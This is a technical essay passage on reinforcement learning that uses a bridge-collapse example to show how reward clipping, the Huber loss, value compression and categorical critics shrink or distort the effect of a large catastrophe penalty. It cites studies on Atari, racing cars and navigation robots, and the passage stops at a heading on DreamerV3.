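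Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver compared DQN's value estimates with the returns its policies earned in six Atari games. The estimates were consistently too high. In two games where they were extremely high, DQN's scores fell as the overestimation began, and Double DQN learned much more stably.

### The deadly triad

In these examples, each error passes from one state to the next without growing. Errors can grow when an algorithm combines function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data, which comes from a different policy than the one whose values the algorithm is learning. Sutton and Barto call this combination the deadly triad.

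The 2018 study by van Hasselt and colleagues illustrates it with a two-state example due to Tsitsiklis and Van Roy. State $s_1$ leads to $s_2$, all rewards are zero, and a single weight $w$ determines both estimates, $w$ for $s_1$ and $2w$ for $s_2$. If the algorithm updates only $s_1$, then

$$\Delta w \propto \gamma \cdot 2w - w = (2\gamma - 1)\,w.$$

For any $\gamma$ above 0.5, $w$ moves away from its correct value of zero. Each update to $s_1$ raises its estimate towards that of $s_2$, but because the two states share a weight, the estimate for $s_2$ rises by twice as much. Enough updates to $s_2$ would correct this, but an off-policy algorithm may not make them.

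With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a learning rate of 0.1, $w$ grows by 9.8% per update. This rate does not depend on the size of the initial error, so $M$ cannot make this system diverge. A large penalty only makes the initial error larger. An error that starts at −100 after a collapse stays 10,000 times as large as one that starts at −0.01, after any number of updates.

A target network slows the growth but doesn't stop it. While the target is fixed, $w$ approaches 1.98 times its value at the last copy, and the next copy then updates the target to match. After ten copies, the error is about 930 times its original size.

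#### Soft divergence on Atari

Van Hasselt and colleagues tested 336 variants of DQN on 57 Atari games, running each variant three times per game. They clipped rewards to between −1 and 1 and used $\gamma = 0.99$, so no true value could exceed $1/(1-0.99) = 100$ in magnitude. They called any estimate beyond this limit soft divergence.

Soft divergence occurred in 61% of plain Q-learning runs. Bootstrapping without a target network and using the same critic to choose and value the next action both contributed. One-step Q-learning diverged softly in 94% of runs, compared with 21% for ten-step targets. Estimates often grew beyond a million and then fell back below 100, but no run's estimates grew without bound. Runs with unrealistic estimates generally scored worse.

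The limit of 100 depends on clipping. With an unclipped penalty of 10,000, an estimate of −5,000 may be correct for a state in which the bridge is about to collapse, or it may be the start of a runaway error. An estimate above 100 is still clearly wrong, because ordinary rewards of at most 1 cannot add up to more than that. The experiments therefore show how often bootstrapping inflates errors when no reward is large, but not how a large penalty would change the result.

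Prioritized replay, which samples transitions with large errors more often, also increased soft divergence, from 52% to 77% for Q-learning. With a rare penalty it has an additional effect that needs no neural network. Suppose the algorithm samples transitions in proportion to their current errors and makes no correction. At the correct estimate of −9.001, it replays collapses as often as successes. The estimate for crossing therefore keeps falling until

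$$0.999\,(1-v)^2 = 0.001\,(v+10{,}000)^2,$$

which gives $v \approx -306$ and an effective penalty of about 307,000. With the partial correction that van Hasselt and colleagues used in some runs, it would be about 132,000. The sturdier bridge could then look too dangerous to cross.

#### Work since 2018

Researchers later found conditions under which the combination is stable, at first mainly for linear critics. Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (2021) proved in *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* that several previously divergent algorithms converge with a target network and ridge regularization, which penalizes large weights. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) describes a stable linear Q-learning method with a target network and truncated estimates. Either method could understate a catastrophe's severity, because ridge regularization pulls estimates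 towards zero and truncation removes part of the penalty if the limit lies closer to zero than $-M$.

Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, showed that neural critics can diverge even without large rewards. They collected 1,000 random samples from a simulated finger-spinning task with rewards between 0 and 1, then updated soft actor-critic up to 100,000 times on those samples alone. Value estimates grew drastically, even for actions in the samples, and the agent needed a long time to unlearn the overestimates.

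Keeping the policy close to the recorded actions reduced the divergence, which suggests that the divergence began with overestimates for actions missing from the data. Adam's momentum probably made it worse. Taking the lower of two critics' estimates, a standard guard against overestimation, was not enough to stop it. Rescaling the critic's last layer of features to unit length did stop it in this test.

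Related work normalizes the activations inside the critic's layers. *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* (2023) recommends this when an agent learns from a fixed dataset, because it limits how much an update for one action changes the estimates for others. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (Gallici, Fellows and Ellis, 2024) proves that this kind of normalization can make off-policy learning converge without a target network. In the bridge example, the penalty would no longer have to wait for ten target-network copies, but it would still have to pass through ten estimates.

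### When bootstrapping makes rare events easier to learn

Bootstrapping can also reduce the amount of data needed. In *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction*, Cheng and Weare (2024) compare direct sampling with least-squares temporal difference learning, which estimates transition probabilities from data and then solves for all the values together. In the settings they study, the relative variance can grow exponentially with the number of states $n$ under direct sampling, but grows no faster than $n^3$ under the least-squares method.

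The advantage comes from splitting a rare event into more common steps. Suppose the bridge collapses only after three stages of damage, each following the last with probability 0.1. The overall probability is still 0.001. With 1,000 observations of each stage, or 3,000 transitions in all, the product of the three estimated probabilities has a relative error of about 16%. Counting collapses directly takes about 37,000 crossings for the same accuracy.

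This works only if the data include enough damaged bridges. If every crossing starts on an intact bridge, only 1% of crossings reach the last stage, and the advantage disappears. Cheng and Weare's theorem requires every non-terminal state to be a starting state with probability at least proportional to $1/n$. In their experiments on chains of up to 80 states, the relative error grew more slowly than $n^3$ when they chose starting states uniformly. The error grew exponentially when they drew starting states from the chain's long-run distribution, and at 80 states the method usually gave no answer.

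The theorem also assumes a fixed policy on a finite chain, with a separate value for each state. Transitions that are not too rare must connect the states, and long jumps must be very unlikely. The original bridge goes from intact to collapsed in one step with probability 0.001, so it has no intermediate steps to exploit. The result does not carry over to DQN, which changes its policy as it learns and updates its estimates a little at a time. Cheng and Weare note that even with a table and a fixed policy, ordinary online temporal difference learning converges very slowly when the event takes a long time to occur.

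### The cost of ending an episode

A terminal target leaves out the rewards the agent could have earned afterwards, so ending the episode adds an implicit penalty to $M$. If an agent earns 1 per step indefinitely and $\gamma = 0.99$, continuing is worth 100, and a catastrophe with $M = 10$ leaves the agent 110 worse off than continuing. If ordinary rewards are negative, as in the glucose study, ending the episode avoids them, which offsets part of $M$.

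The absorbing state that Thomas and colleagues used spreads the penalty over time. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a charge of $C = 100$ at every step adds up to a discounted total of 10,000. But a critic that starts at zero and uses one-step targets learns this sum by bootstrapping, and after $k$ copying periods its estimate is only $-C(1-\gamma^k)/(1-\gamma)$. The estimate reaches −100 after one period and −585 after six, and takes 69 periods to get halfway to −10,000. Spreading the penalty avoids a sudden target of −10,000, but the effective penalty at the bridge stays below the threshold of 499 for the first five periods.

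#### Collisions with recovery

Honda, Kada and Hosogaya (2026), in *ReBound*, studied the implicit penalty in a one-tenth-scale racing car. After a collision, a separate controller backed the car away from the wall and driving resumed. The usual terminal target ignored the driving that followed. Honda and colleagues call the lost value a "hidden collision penalty". If the collision is the current step and recovery takes $\tau_{\text{res}}$ steps, it equals the expected value of

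$$\gamma^{1+\tau_{\text{res}}}\,V(s_{\text{recovered}}).$$

On one simulated course, the value of driving far from any collision was about 26, and recovery took 38 steps on average. The hidden penalty was therefore about 18, while the explicit collision penalty was at most 3 at the course's speed limit.

ReBound bootstraps from the state after recovery and discounts it by the actual recovery time. It also subtracts a running average from every reward, a step known as reward centering, to keep the estimates in a manageable range. Honda and colleagues tested these changes separately and together, with five training runs per method. Test episodes ended at the first collision or after 500 steps. The table gives average returns, with the share of episodes that ended in a collision in brackets:

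| Target after a collision | LabTrack-Sim | MoscowRaceway | Oschersleben |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Terminal | 52.9 (70%) | 136.3 (87%) | 161.9 (73%) |
| Terminal, with reward centering | 18.2 (23%) | 110.7 (73%) | 118.9 (63%) |
| Bootstrapped, as if recovery were instant | 11.1 (100%) | 84.5 (100%) | 52.7 (100%) |
| Bootstrapped, with actual recovery time | 47.4 (50%) | 130.6 (97%) | 83.9 (93%) |
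| ReBound (actual recovery time and reward centering) | 139.7 (3%) | 234.8 (30%) | 220.7 (33%) |

Removing the hidden penalty was not enough. Without reward centering, the car earned less with the new target than with the terminal target on all three courses. With both changes, it collided far less often, even though its critic assigned a smaller penalty to collisions. Honda and colleagues attribute this to a target that is easier to learn. The terminal target dropped sharply just before a collision, and its critic smoothed out the drop. ReBound's target fell by only about a third there, and its critic followed it more closely.

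Even so, ReBound's target does not guarantee an accurate critic. In a separate test with small critics, Honda and colleagues varied the recovery time. With a recovery time of 640 steps, the critic should have kept about 0.2% of the value of later driving, but it kept 31%.

On a real track, with one training run per method, ReBound averaged a return of 68 and a speed of 2.0 m/s, while the terminal target averaged a return of 3.9 and a speed of 1.4 m/s. In simulation, applying ReBound to soft actor-critic improved the return on two courses but reduced it from 256.5 to 186.8 on the third. Honda and colleagues leave irrecoverable failures to future work. The terminal target is correct for those failures because there is no later driving to count.

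#### Terminal targets without immediate resets

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?*, kept the terminal target for collisions, a reward of −10 with no bootstrapping, but let their navigation robots stay in the same scene until they had used up a budget of collisions. They left the first collision-free step after each collision out of the replay buffer so that the critic would not learn to treat contact with an obstacle as an ordinary situation.

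With a budget of two collisions, the final success rate rose from 93% to 96% in the training environment and from 74% to 80% in an unseen one, averaged over ten training runs. The robots also reached success rates of 50%, 70% and 80% at least 36.7% sooner than those that reset after every collision. A budget of 50 did worse than resetting every time, probably because a stuck robot kept adding nearly identical collisions to the buffer. Storing a collision only if the robot's heading had changed by at least a set angle made the results much less sensitive to the budget.

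## Reward clipping in DQN and after

The problems described so far all start when the learner receives a reward of −10,000. The simplest remedy is reward clipping, which DQN made standard practice. It limits every reward to a fixed range before the learner uses it.

Mnih and colleagues wanted a single network design, learning algorithm and set of hyperparameters to work on seven Atari games whose scores differed widely in scale. They replaced every nonzero reward with its sign. This clipping limited the size of the critic's errors, so one learning rate could work for all the games, but they acknowledged that it hid how large each reward was. The better-known 2015 version of DQN kept the clipping and played 49 games.

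Atari games differ greatly in the scale of their scores. *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023) gives the highest possible score as 10 in Surround and 89 million in Video Pinball.

"Clipping" can mean two rules. In the 2013 paper, DQN replaces each reward with its sign, whereas later papers often describe DQN as limiting rewards to the range from −1 to +1. Atari scores change in whole points, so the two rules give identical rewards there. They differ for a reward of 0.5, which the agent receives for taking the detour in the bridge example.

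### Clipping at the bridge

| Rule | Successful crossing | Collapse | Detour | Value of crossing | Better action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No clipping | 1 | −10,000 | 0.5 | −9.001 | detour |
| Limit to −1 to +1 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.998 | cross |
| Replace with sign | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0.998 | detour |

Limiting rewards to the range turns the penalty of 10,000 into a penalty of 1:

$$Q(\text{cross}) = 0.999 \times 1 + 0.001 \times (-1) = 0.998$$

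The detour is still worth 0.5, but clipping reduces the penalty to 1, far below the threshold of 499 at which the detour becomes the better choice. The agent therefore crosses every time. Raising $M$ to a million makes no difference, because clipping turns every penalty of 1 or more into a reward of −1.

The sign rule gives the right action here only by accident. It raises the detour's reward to 1, so a safe crossing earns no more than the detour, and the agent prefers the detour by 0.002. For the same reason, the agent would avoid the sturdier bridge, which it should cross. If the alternative were to stay on the bank for a reward of 0, crossing a bridge with collapse probability $p$ would be worth $1 - 2p$, so the agent would cross any bridge that holds more than half the time. With the full penalty of 10,000, it should accept a collapse risk of at most about 1 in 10,000.

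Under either rule, a few small losses can outweigh a disaster. Suppose the safe road has three potholes, each with a reward of −1, before its final reward of 0.5, and the only other route is a bridge that is certain to collapse. Ignoring discounting, the safe road is worth −2.5 and the collapse −10,000. Clipping rewards to [−1, 1] leaves the safe road at −2.5 but raises the collapse to −1, so the agent chooses the bridge. The sign rule leads to the same choice even if the reward for each pothole is only −0.01.

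Because of this limit, Saunders and colleagues could not make the catastrophe penalty in Space Invaders larger than the discounted return. The catastrophe was the agent shooting its own defensive barriers.

#### Ways around the limit

A designer could spread the penalty over many steps, as Thomas and colleagues did with their absorbing state. Clipping would still limit each step's penalty to 1, and with $\gamma = 0.99$ an endless series of such penalties has a discounted total of 100, well below 499.

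Ending the episode also costs the agent its future rewards, but in the bridge example this isn't enough either. Suppose the agent faces the same choice again after every safe trip, for ever. With clipped rewards and $\gamma = 0.99$, always crossing is worth

$$\frac{0.998}{1 - 0.999 \times 0.99} \approx 90.8,$$

while always taking the detour is worth 50. The prospect of losing future rewards lowers the threshold for $M$ only from 499 to about 450.

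Changing the ratio between the limit and the ordinary rewards does work. If the designer first divides all rewards by 10,000, a collapse gives a reward of exactly −1 and a successful crossing gives 0.0001, so limiting rewards to the range from −1 to 1 changes nothing and the full severity is kept. But the critic then has to distinguish a crossing from a detour by a difference of 0.00005 while collapses still produce errors of about 1, so the original scale problem returns. Dividing by 10,000 doesn't help with the sign rule, because the signs stay the same.

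### Clipped and unclipped agents on 57 games

"Learning values across many orders of magnitude" (van Hasselt et al., 2016) gives the fullest comparison, with results for three versions of Double DQN on 57 Atari games. The first version clipped both rewards and prediction errors, as DQN had done. The second clipped neither, and the third also left both unclipped but added PopArt, which rescales the network's value targets using running statistics.

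Van Hasselt and colleagues published game scores only for the versions with clipping and with PopArt. The version with neither was hard to tune because the size of its gradients varied so much between games. They calculated the median gradient norm for each game and the range that covered 95% of games. Without clipping or PopArt, this range spanned more than six orders of magnitude, so any single step size was far too small for some games and far too large for others. Clipping reduced the range to almost four orders of magnitude, and PopArt reduced it to less than two.

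After 200 million frames of training, the best agent in each game played 100 evaluation episodes of up to 30 minutes. Scores were rescaled so that random play counted as 0% and a human tester as 100%. The unclipped agent with PopArt did at least as well as the clipped agent on 32 of the 57 games. The median difference was +0.4% and the mean difference +34%.

The median and the count are more trustworthy than the mean, because the reported mean does not match the one calculated from the published raw scores. Under the paper's formula, the drop in Video Pinball alone lowers the mean by about 315 percentage points, while all the gains in other games together raise it by only about 100.

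Individual games changed far more than the median suggests:

| Game | Random play | Human tester | Clipped | Unclipped, with PopArt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | 20.9 | 20.6 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 6,952 | 2,711 | 4,964 |
| Centipede | 2,091 | 12,017 | 5,409 | 49,066 |
| Gopher | 258 | 2,413 | 14,841 | 56,218 |
| Time Pilot | 3,568 | 5,229 | 8,339 | 4,870 |
| Star Gunner | 664 | 10,250 | 60,142 | 589 |
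| Video Pinball | 16,257 | 17,668 | 309,942 | 56,287 |

In effect, clipping makes an agent maximize how often it is rewarded instead of how much. Ms. Pac-Man shows this most clearly. Eating a ghost can earn up to 1,600 points, and van Hasselt and colleagues give the reward for a pellet as 25. Clipping reduced both to 1, so the agent had no incentive to prefer ghosts to pellets. The unclipped agent learned to hunt ghosts and scored almost twice as much as the clipped one.

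In Time Pilot, the clipped agent did better. The unclipped agent learned to shoot a mothership quickly, which earned many points and advanced it to the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, which was safer and scored more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute this partly to the discount factor of 0.99, under which both agents took account of only the next dozen or so seconds, so the unclipped agent pursued the game's true rewards over too short a horizon.

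The third version also dropped error clipping and added PopArt, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reward clipping. Any of these changes could have caused the unclipped agent to score below random play in Star Gunner. The results, especially the behaviour observed in Ms. Pac-Man, are strong evidence that clipping changes what an agent pursues. However, they concern large gains rather than large losses, and the researchers did not add a catastrophe penalty to any game.

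### The case for clipping

Clipping solves the problem it was designed for. In the bridge example, it cuts the critic's error at a collapse from about 10,000 to about 2, and the standard deviation of the return from 316 to 0.06. A Virginia Tech lecture slide credited to David Silver, one of DQN's authors, lists the same benefits: clipping keeps value estimates from growing too large and keeps gradients well conditioned.

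Shared settings also matter because, without them, a researcher who tests an algorithm on 57 games might have to tune the learning rate 57 times, and it would be hard to tell whether a better score came from the algorithm or the tuning. *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* points out that clipping also makes learning signals denser, because every nonzero reward counts equally.

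Clipping rewards to between −1 and +1 has no effect when they all already lie in that range. In Pong, for example, each point is worth +1 or −1, and the clipped and unclipped agents scored almost the same. When rewards are larger but similar in size, the clipped total is roughly proportional to the original total. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes clipping as often acceptable for learning robust behaviour, though not equivalent to optimizing the original score.

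None of these conditions holds for a catastrophe penalty. A designer chooses a large $M$ because the disaster is much worse than any other outcome. Clipping works well when reward magnitudes carry little information, but here it removes the information about how severe the disaster is. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) calls this loss an aliasing effect, since very different game states can produce the same clipped reward. The reward becomes partially observable, and more training can't recover the missing information.

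### Which libraries clip by default

Clipping is still a common default for Atari in 2026, although the libraries do not agree on it:

| Library | Default for Atari | Rule when on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ALE vector environment | on | limit to −1 to +1 |
| Stable-Baselines3's `AtariWrapper` | on | sign |
| RLlib | on | sign, or limits the user sets |
| EnvPool | off | sign |

The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) is the standard software interface to the Atari games. The Farama Foundation's *ALE Vector Environment Guide* documents a fast version that runs many games in parallel, with `reward_clipping=True` by default. Users must turn clipping off to reproduce the usual preprocessing from Gymnasium, a widely used library of environments, so two setups that look interchangeable can train on different rewards. An older edition of the guide does not list reward clipping among the options.

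Stable-Baselines3's *Atari Wrappers* describes `AtariWrapper`, a component that applies the standard preprocessing between the game and the agent. Its `clip_reward` option, which is on by default, replaces each reward with its sign. The clipping applies only to environments that the user wraps.

According to Ray's *Algorithm Configuration API*, RLlib's `clip_rewards` setting defaults to `None`, which applies sign clipping to Atari environments and no clipping elsewhere. RLlib tries to detect Atari environments automatically unless the user specifies the type. Setting `clip_rewards` to `True` turns on sign clipping for any environment, and `False` turns it off. The user can also set a single limit or separate lower and upper limits. In the bridge example, a limit of 10,000 would leave the rewards unchanged, while a limit of 100 would reduce the penalty to 100.

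EnvPool, another library for running environments in parallel, offers sign clipping but leaves it off by default.

With these defaults, RLlib would not clip the rewards in a custom bridge task. Clipping is a greater risk for someone who adds a catastrophe penalty to an Atari game, as Saunders and colleagues did, or who copies an Atari setup for a new task. If the penalty is part of the reward that enters `AtariWrapper`, the wrapper reduces it to −1. If another wrapper adds the penalty afterwards, it keeps its full size, but the ordinary rewards have already become +1 or −1, so the penalty's size relative to them may still differ from what the designer intended.

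### How to notice clipping

Published scores do not show whether an agent was trained on clipped rewards. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026), for instance, trains the policy and critic on rewards of −1, 0 and +1 but reports the raw game scores. This has been normal practice since DQN and is the right way to measure performance, but a reader who sees a score in the thousands can easily assume that the agent learned from the unclipped rewards.

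Configuration files can also fail to show that rewards are clipped. One Stable-Baselines3 configuration published on Hugging Face, a site for sharing trained models, names `AtariWrapper` but does not mention that this wrapper clips rewards by default. The only setting with "clip" in its name is `clip_range`, which limits PPO's policy changes, so a user has to know the wrapper's defaults to realize that rewards are clipped too.

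The most direct way to check for clipping is to record the rewards in the batch that the learner trains on. If they are only −1, 0 or +1 although the task gives other rewards, something is applying the sign rule. Recording the environment's output can miss clipping that happens later. `AtariWrapper` changes the reward before the agent receives it, so its output shows the clipping, but RLlib clips during later processing, so the environment's output would still contain −10,000.

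Another good test is to change $M$. With the random seed fixed and the computation deterministic, a designer can train once with $M = 10{,}000$ and once with $M = 1{,}000{,}000$. If both runs include a catastrophe and produce identical weights, the size of the penalty is not affecting training. The test needs a catastrophe in the data, so when catastrophes are rare, it is easier to trigger one deliberately in a simulator.

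## Losses and value encodings that stop estimating the mean

A reward of −10,000 affects the value estimate in proportion to its size only if the critic estimates the mean return. Many critics do not, so an agent can receive the full penalty and still learn almost nothing from its size. Some critics use a loss that limits the effect of large errors. Others store values in a compressed form, or as probabilities over a fixed set of returns.

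In the bridge example, the critic's estimate $v$ for crossing settles where the pull of the successes balances the pull of the collapses:

$$0.999\,\psi(v-1) + 0.001\,\psi(v+M) = 0$$

Here $\psi$ is the derivative of the loss, which sets how strongly an error of a given size moves the estimate. For half the squared error, $\psi(e) = e$ and the solution is the mean, $v = 0.999 - 0.001M$, so each extra unit of $M$ lowers the estimate by 0.001. If $\psi$ has an upper limit, raising $M$ no longer changes the estimate once the error at a collapse is large enough for $\psi$ to reach that limit.

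### Error clipping and the Huber loss

The Huber loss is squared for small errors and linear for large ones:

$$H_\kappa(e) = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2}e^2 & \text{if } |e| \le \kappa \\ \kappa|e| - \tfrac{1}{2}\kappa^2 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Its derivative is the error itself, limited to the range from $-\kappa$ to $\kappa$, which is why people also call it error clipping. With the common threshold $\kappa = 1$, a collapse pulls the estimate down with a strength of 1, however large $M$ is. The balance becomes

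$$0.999\,(v-1) + 0.001 \times 1 = 0, \qquad v = 1 - \frac{0.001}{0.999} \approx 0.999.$$

When the estimate is near 1, an error of −1 corresponds to a target of 0, so the critic treats a collapse as an episode with zero return. The effective penalty is about 0.001, less than the penalty of 1 that reward clipping leaves. For a collapse probability $p$ below one half, the estimate is $1 - p/(1-p)$, so the agent would cross any bridge that holds more than two thirds of the time.

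A higher threshold restores part of the penalty. In general the effective penalty is $\kappa/(1-p) - 1$, up to the full $M$:

| Threshold $\kappa$ | Value of crossing | Effective penalty | Better action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.001 | cross |
| 100 | 0.900 | 99 | cross |
| 1,000 | −0.001 | 1,000 | detour |
| 9,991 or more | −9.001 | 10,000 | detour |

The threshold is in units of reward, so the reward scale now matters. Dividing all rewards by 1,000 and keeping $\kappa = 1$ gives the same result as using the original rewards with $\kappa = 1{,}000$. Schaul and colleagues note that in a simple agent, it often makes no difference whether one rescales the rewards, the errors or the loss, but a Huber loss or gradient clipping breaks this equivalence.

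Turning off reward clipping is therefore not enough to keep the penalty. Changing $M$ and comparing the trained weights will expose the problem, but recording the rewards in a training batch won't, because they still include the −10,000.

#### When outcomes are certain

With the Huber loss, the estimate eventually reaches the correct value if each action has only one outcome. Suppose the bridge always collapses, so every target is −10,000. The error then disappears only when the estimate reaches −10,000. But with a table of values and a learning rate of 0.01, each update lowers the estimate by at most 0.01. Getting from 1 to within 1 of the target takes a million updates, compared with about 920 for the squared loss. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) likewise say in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* that absolute and Huber losses "stagnate learning" when targets are large.

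Slow learning may not matter if the alternative is good. The estimate for the certain collapse falls below the detour's value of 0.5 after 50 updates, but if the detour were worth −100, the agent would need about 10,100 updates to rank the two correctly.

#### Clipping the average error

Patterson, Liao and White (2022), in *Robust Losses for Learning Value Functions*, draw a distinction between two uses of the Huber loss. DQN and similar algorithms apply it to each sampled error and then average. Patterson and colleagues apply it to the average error in each state:

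$$\mathbb{E}[H_\kappa(\delta)] \quad \text{(DQN)} \qquad\qquad H_\kappa(\mathbb{E}[\delta]) \quad \text{(their loss)}$$

At the bridge, the average error for crossing is $-9.001 - v$. This is zero at $v = -9.001$ for any threshold, so the value learned with their loss includes the full penalty. More generally, if the critic can give every state its own value, their loss has the same solution as the squared version, the true expected return. The two losses differ when states share parameters, because the Huber version gives less weight to states with very large average errors.

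Patterson and colleagues say it is an open question what solution DQN's own update reaches in the long run, because the targets depend on the critic's estimates and change with the target network. This difficulty does not arise for the bridge because it involves no bootstrapping.

Their loss is harder to use, since a single sample doesn't reveal the average error. They train a second estimator to predict it and clip the prediction to get $h$. Their control algorithm, QRC-Huber, then changes the critic's parameters in the direction

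$$\delta\,\nabla Q(s,a) - \gamma\,h(s,a)\,\nabla \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

When a catastrophe ends the episode, there is no next state, so the second term disappears and leaves the ordinary update with the unclipped error. QRC-Huber therefore still estimates the mean at the bridge, but the critic is still exposed to an error of 10,000.

#### What the experiments tested

Patterson and colleagues motivate their work with Cliff World, in which an agent walks along a cliff and receives a large negative reward for stepping off. They argue that the agent needs to know only that stepping off is worse than walking on, so a critic that fits the exact size of the loss wastes capacity. The argument is good when the agent controls whether it falls, but at the bridge the size of the loss determines whether a risk of 1 in 1,000 is worth taking.

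Patterson and colleagues ran each algorithm 100 times on Cliff World and four other control tasks. QRC-Huber was among the best on all five, while its squared-error counterpart did poorly on Cliff World. DQN, which clips individual errors, did far worse than QRC-Huber on four of the five, although they tried 120 combinations of settings for DQN and only 6 for QRC-Huber. QRC-Huber also came first on five miniature Atari games, but no reward in those games exceeds 1.

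Another of their test problems is more like the bridge. The agent has a 1% chance of ending the episode at once with a reward of −1,000, and otherwise enters a random walk through 49 states. The critic has to represent all the values with only five features. Applying the Huber loss to average errors gave a slightly more accurate solution than using the squared error. But accuracy was measured by averaging the error over all states, so a critic could score well by fitting the many ordinary states, even if it fitted the dangerous one badly.

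### Squared loss on compressed values

Another way to tame large targets is to compress them before the critic learns them. The critic fits $f(y)$ instead of $y$ with a squared loss, and the algorithm applies the inverse function to read out a value. Hafner and colleagues propose a logarithm that also works for negative numbers:

$$\text{symlog}(x) = \text{sign}(x)\ln(|x|+1), \qquad \text{symexp}(x) = \text{sign}(x)\,(e^{|x|}-1)$$

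Under symlog a successful crossing becomes 0.693 and a collapse becomes −9.21. The largest error falls from about 10,000 to about 10, and no two different rewards get the same code. The squared loss then settles on the average of the codes:

$$0.999 \times 0.693 - 0.001 \times 9.21 = 0.683, \qquad \text{symexp}(0.683) \approx 0.98$$

The effective penalty is about 19, so the agent crosses. Unlike with the Huber loss, a larger $M$ increases this penalty, but only logarithmically. The detour becomes the better choice only if $M$ exceeds $10^{124}$.

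#### The square-root transform

Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018), in *Observe and Look Further*, used a gentler compression. They wanted a DQN-style agent to learn from unclipped Atari scores. Their transform is

$$h(z) = \text{sign}(z)\left(\sqrt{|z|+1}-1\right) + \varepsilon z, \qquad \varepsilon = 0.01.$$

They included the linear term $\varepsilon z$ to keep the inverse function well behaved. At the bridge it also carries much of the penalty. A success becomes 0.424 and a collapse becomes −199, of which the linear term contributes −100. With a squared loss, the outcome depends heavily on $\varepsilon$:

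| $\varepsilon$ | Value of crossing | Effective penalty | Better action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.73 | 270 | cross |
| 0.001 | 0.70 | 296 | cross |
| 0.01 | 0.488 | 511 | detour |
| 0.1 | −1.16 | 2,160 | detour |

At $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the critic narrowly passes the test of 499. The smallest penalty that makes the agent take the detour is about 9,670, so with $M = 9{,}000$, eighteen times the exact threshold, the agent would cross.

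Pohlen and colleagues applied the Huber loss with a threshold of 1 to the transformed errors, instead of a squared loss. This further limits how much a collapse affects the estimate. The estimate for crossing is then about 0.997, and the effective penalty is about 2.

On its intended task, the larger version of their agent beat an average human player on 40 of 42 Atari games with a single set of hyperparameters. Those results concern scores of very different sizes and don't contradict the calculation for a rare loss.

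#### Jensen's inequality

The problem is that averaging and compressing don't commute. van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019), in *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, explain this for positive returns with Jensen's inequality:

$$\mathbb{E}[\ln X] \le \ln \mathbb{E}[X]$$

The logarithm flattens as its input grows, so an average taken in log space gives large outcomes too little weight. The value comes out too low for positive returns and too high for losses, where symlog mirrors the logarithm. The true mean of −9.001 has the code −2.30, but the average of the two outcomes' codes is +0.68.

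If an action always has the same outcome, there is nothing to average, and applying the inverse function recovers the exact value. Pohlen and colleagues proved more generally that, in a deterministic task, learning with any strictly increasing transform converges to the transformed optimal values, so the best actions remain the best. The same is true in random tasks if the transform only multiplies values by a positive constant. For their own transform in random tasks, they showed only that learning converges to some fixed point under certain assumptions, and that point need not correspond to the true values.

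Whether an outcome counts as deterministic depends on what the critic can distinguish. If a bridge collapses only when it has a hidden crack, its physics is deterministic, but a critic that can't see the crack still has to average over the bridge collapsing and holding.

#### Averaging before compressing

Van Seijen and colleagues repair the method by averaging in ordinary units first. Given the current value $v$ and a target $y$, they compute an intermediate target

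$$\hat{u} = v + \beta\,(y - v)$$

with a small step size $\beta$, and then move the compressed value towards the compressed $\hat{u}$. They prove that this converges to the transformed optimal values even in random environments. Compression does little harm here because $\hat{u}$ stays close to $v$, and over a short distance the curve is almost straight.

How short the distance has to be depends on $M$. These are the effective penalties if a symlog critic at the bridge uses the same two stages, with a small second step:

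| Step size $\beta$ | Effective penalty |
| --- | --- |
| 1 (no averaging) | 19 |
| 0.1 | 140 |
| 0.01 | 660 |
| 0.001 | 5,800 |

Even with a step size of 0.01, a collapse moves the intermediate target by 100, and the curve is noticeably nonlinear over that distance. Recovering most of the penalty requires a step size of about 0.001 or less, so the critic has to average over thousands of crossings, just as an ordinary critic does.

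### Categorical critics

A categorical critic treats value estimation as classification. Its network assigns a probability $p_i$ to each return $b_i$ in a fixed list $b_1, \dots, b_K$, whose entries are called bins. The value estimate is the weighted average $\sum_i p_i b_i$.

A target between two bins becomes a pair of weights that sum to 1, with more weight on the nearer bin. With bins at 0 and 2, for example, a target of 0.5 puts 0.75 on the first and 0.25 on the second. This is a two-hot encoding, and its weighted average is exactly the original target. The network learns by minimizing the cross-entropy between its probabilities and the encoded targets. Over many samples, the best probabilities are the averages of the encodings, so the value is

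$$\sum_i b_i\,\mathbb{E}[\text{twohot}_i(y)] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i b_i\,\text{twohot}_i(y)\Big] = \mathbb{E}[y].$$

A categorical critic thus estimates the mean, on the condition that every target lies within the range of the bins.

#### A range that stops short

C51, an early and influential categorical critic, has 51 evenly spaced bins, from −10 to 10 in its usual Atari configuration. A return below −10 counts as −10. The value of crossing becomes

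$$0.999 \times 1 + 0.001 \times (-10) = 0.989,$$

which means an effective penalty of 10. The lower end of the range acts as a limit on $M$, and any range that stops above −499 leads the agent to cross.

Stretching the range moves evenly spaced bins further apart. If 51 bins cover −10,000 to 10, they are about 200 apart. The difference of 0.5 between a successful crossing and the detour then corresponds to moving 0.25% of the probability from one bin to the next, so a small error in the network's probabilities could reverse the ranking of two ordinary actions.

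#### DreamerV3

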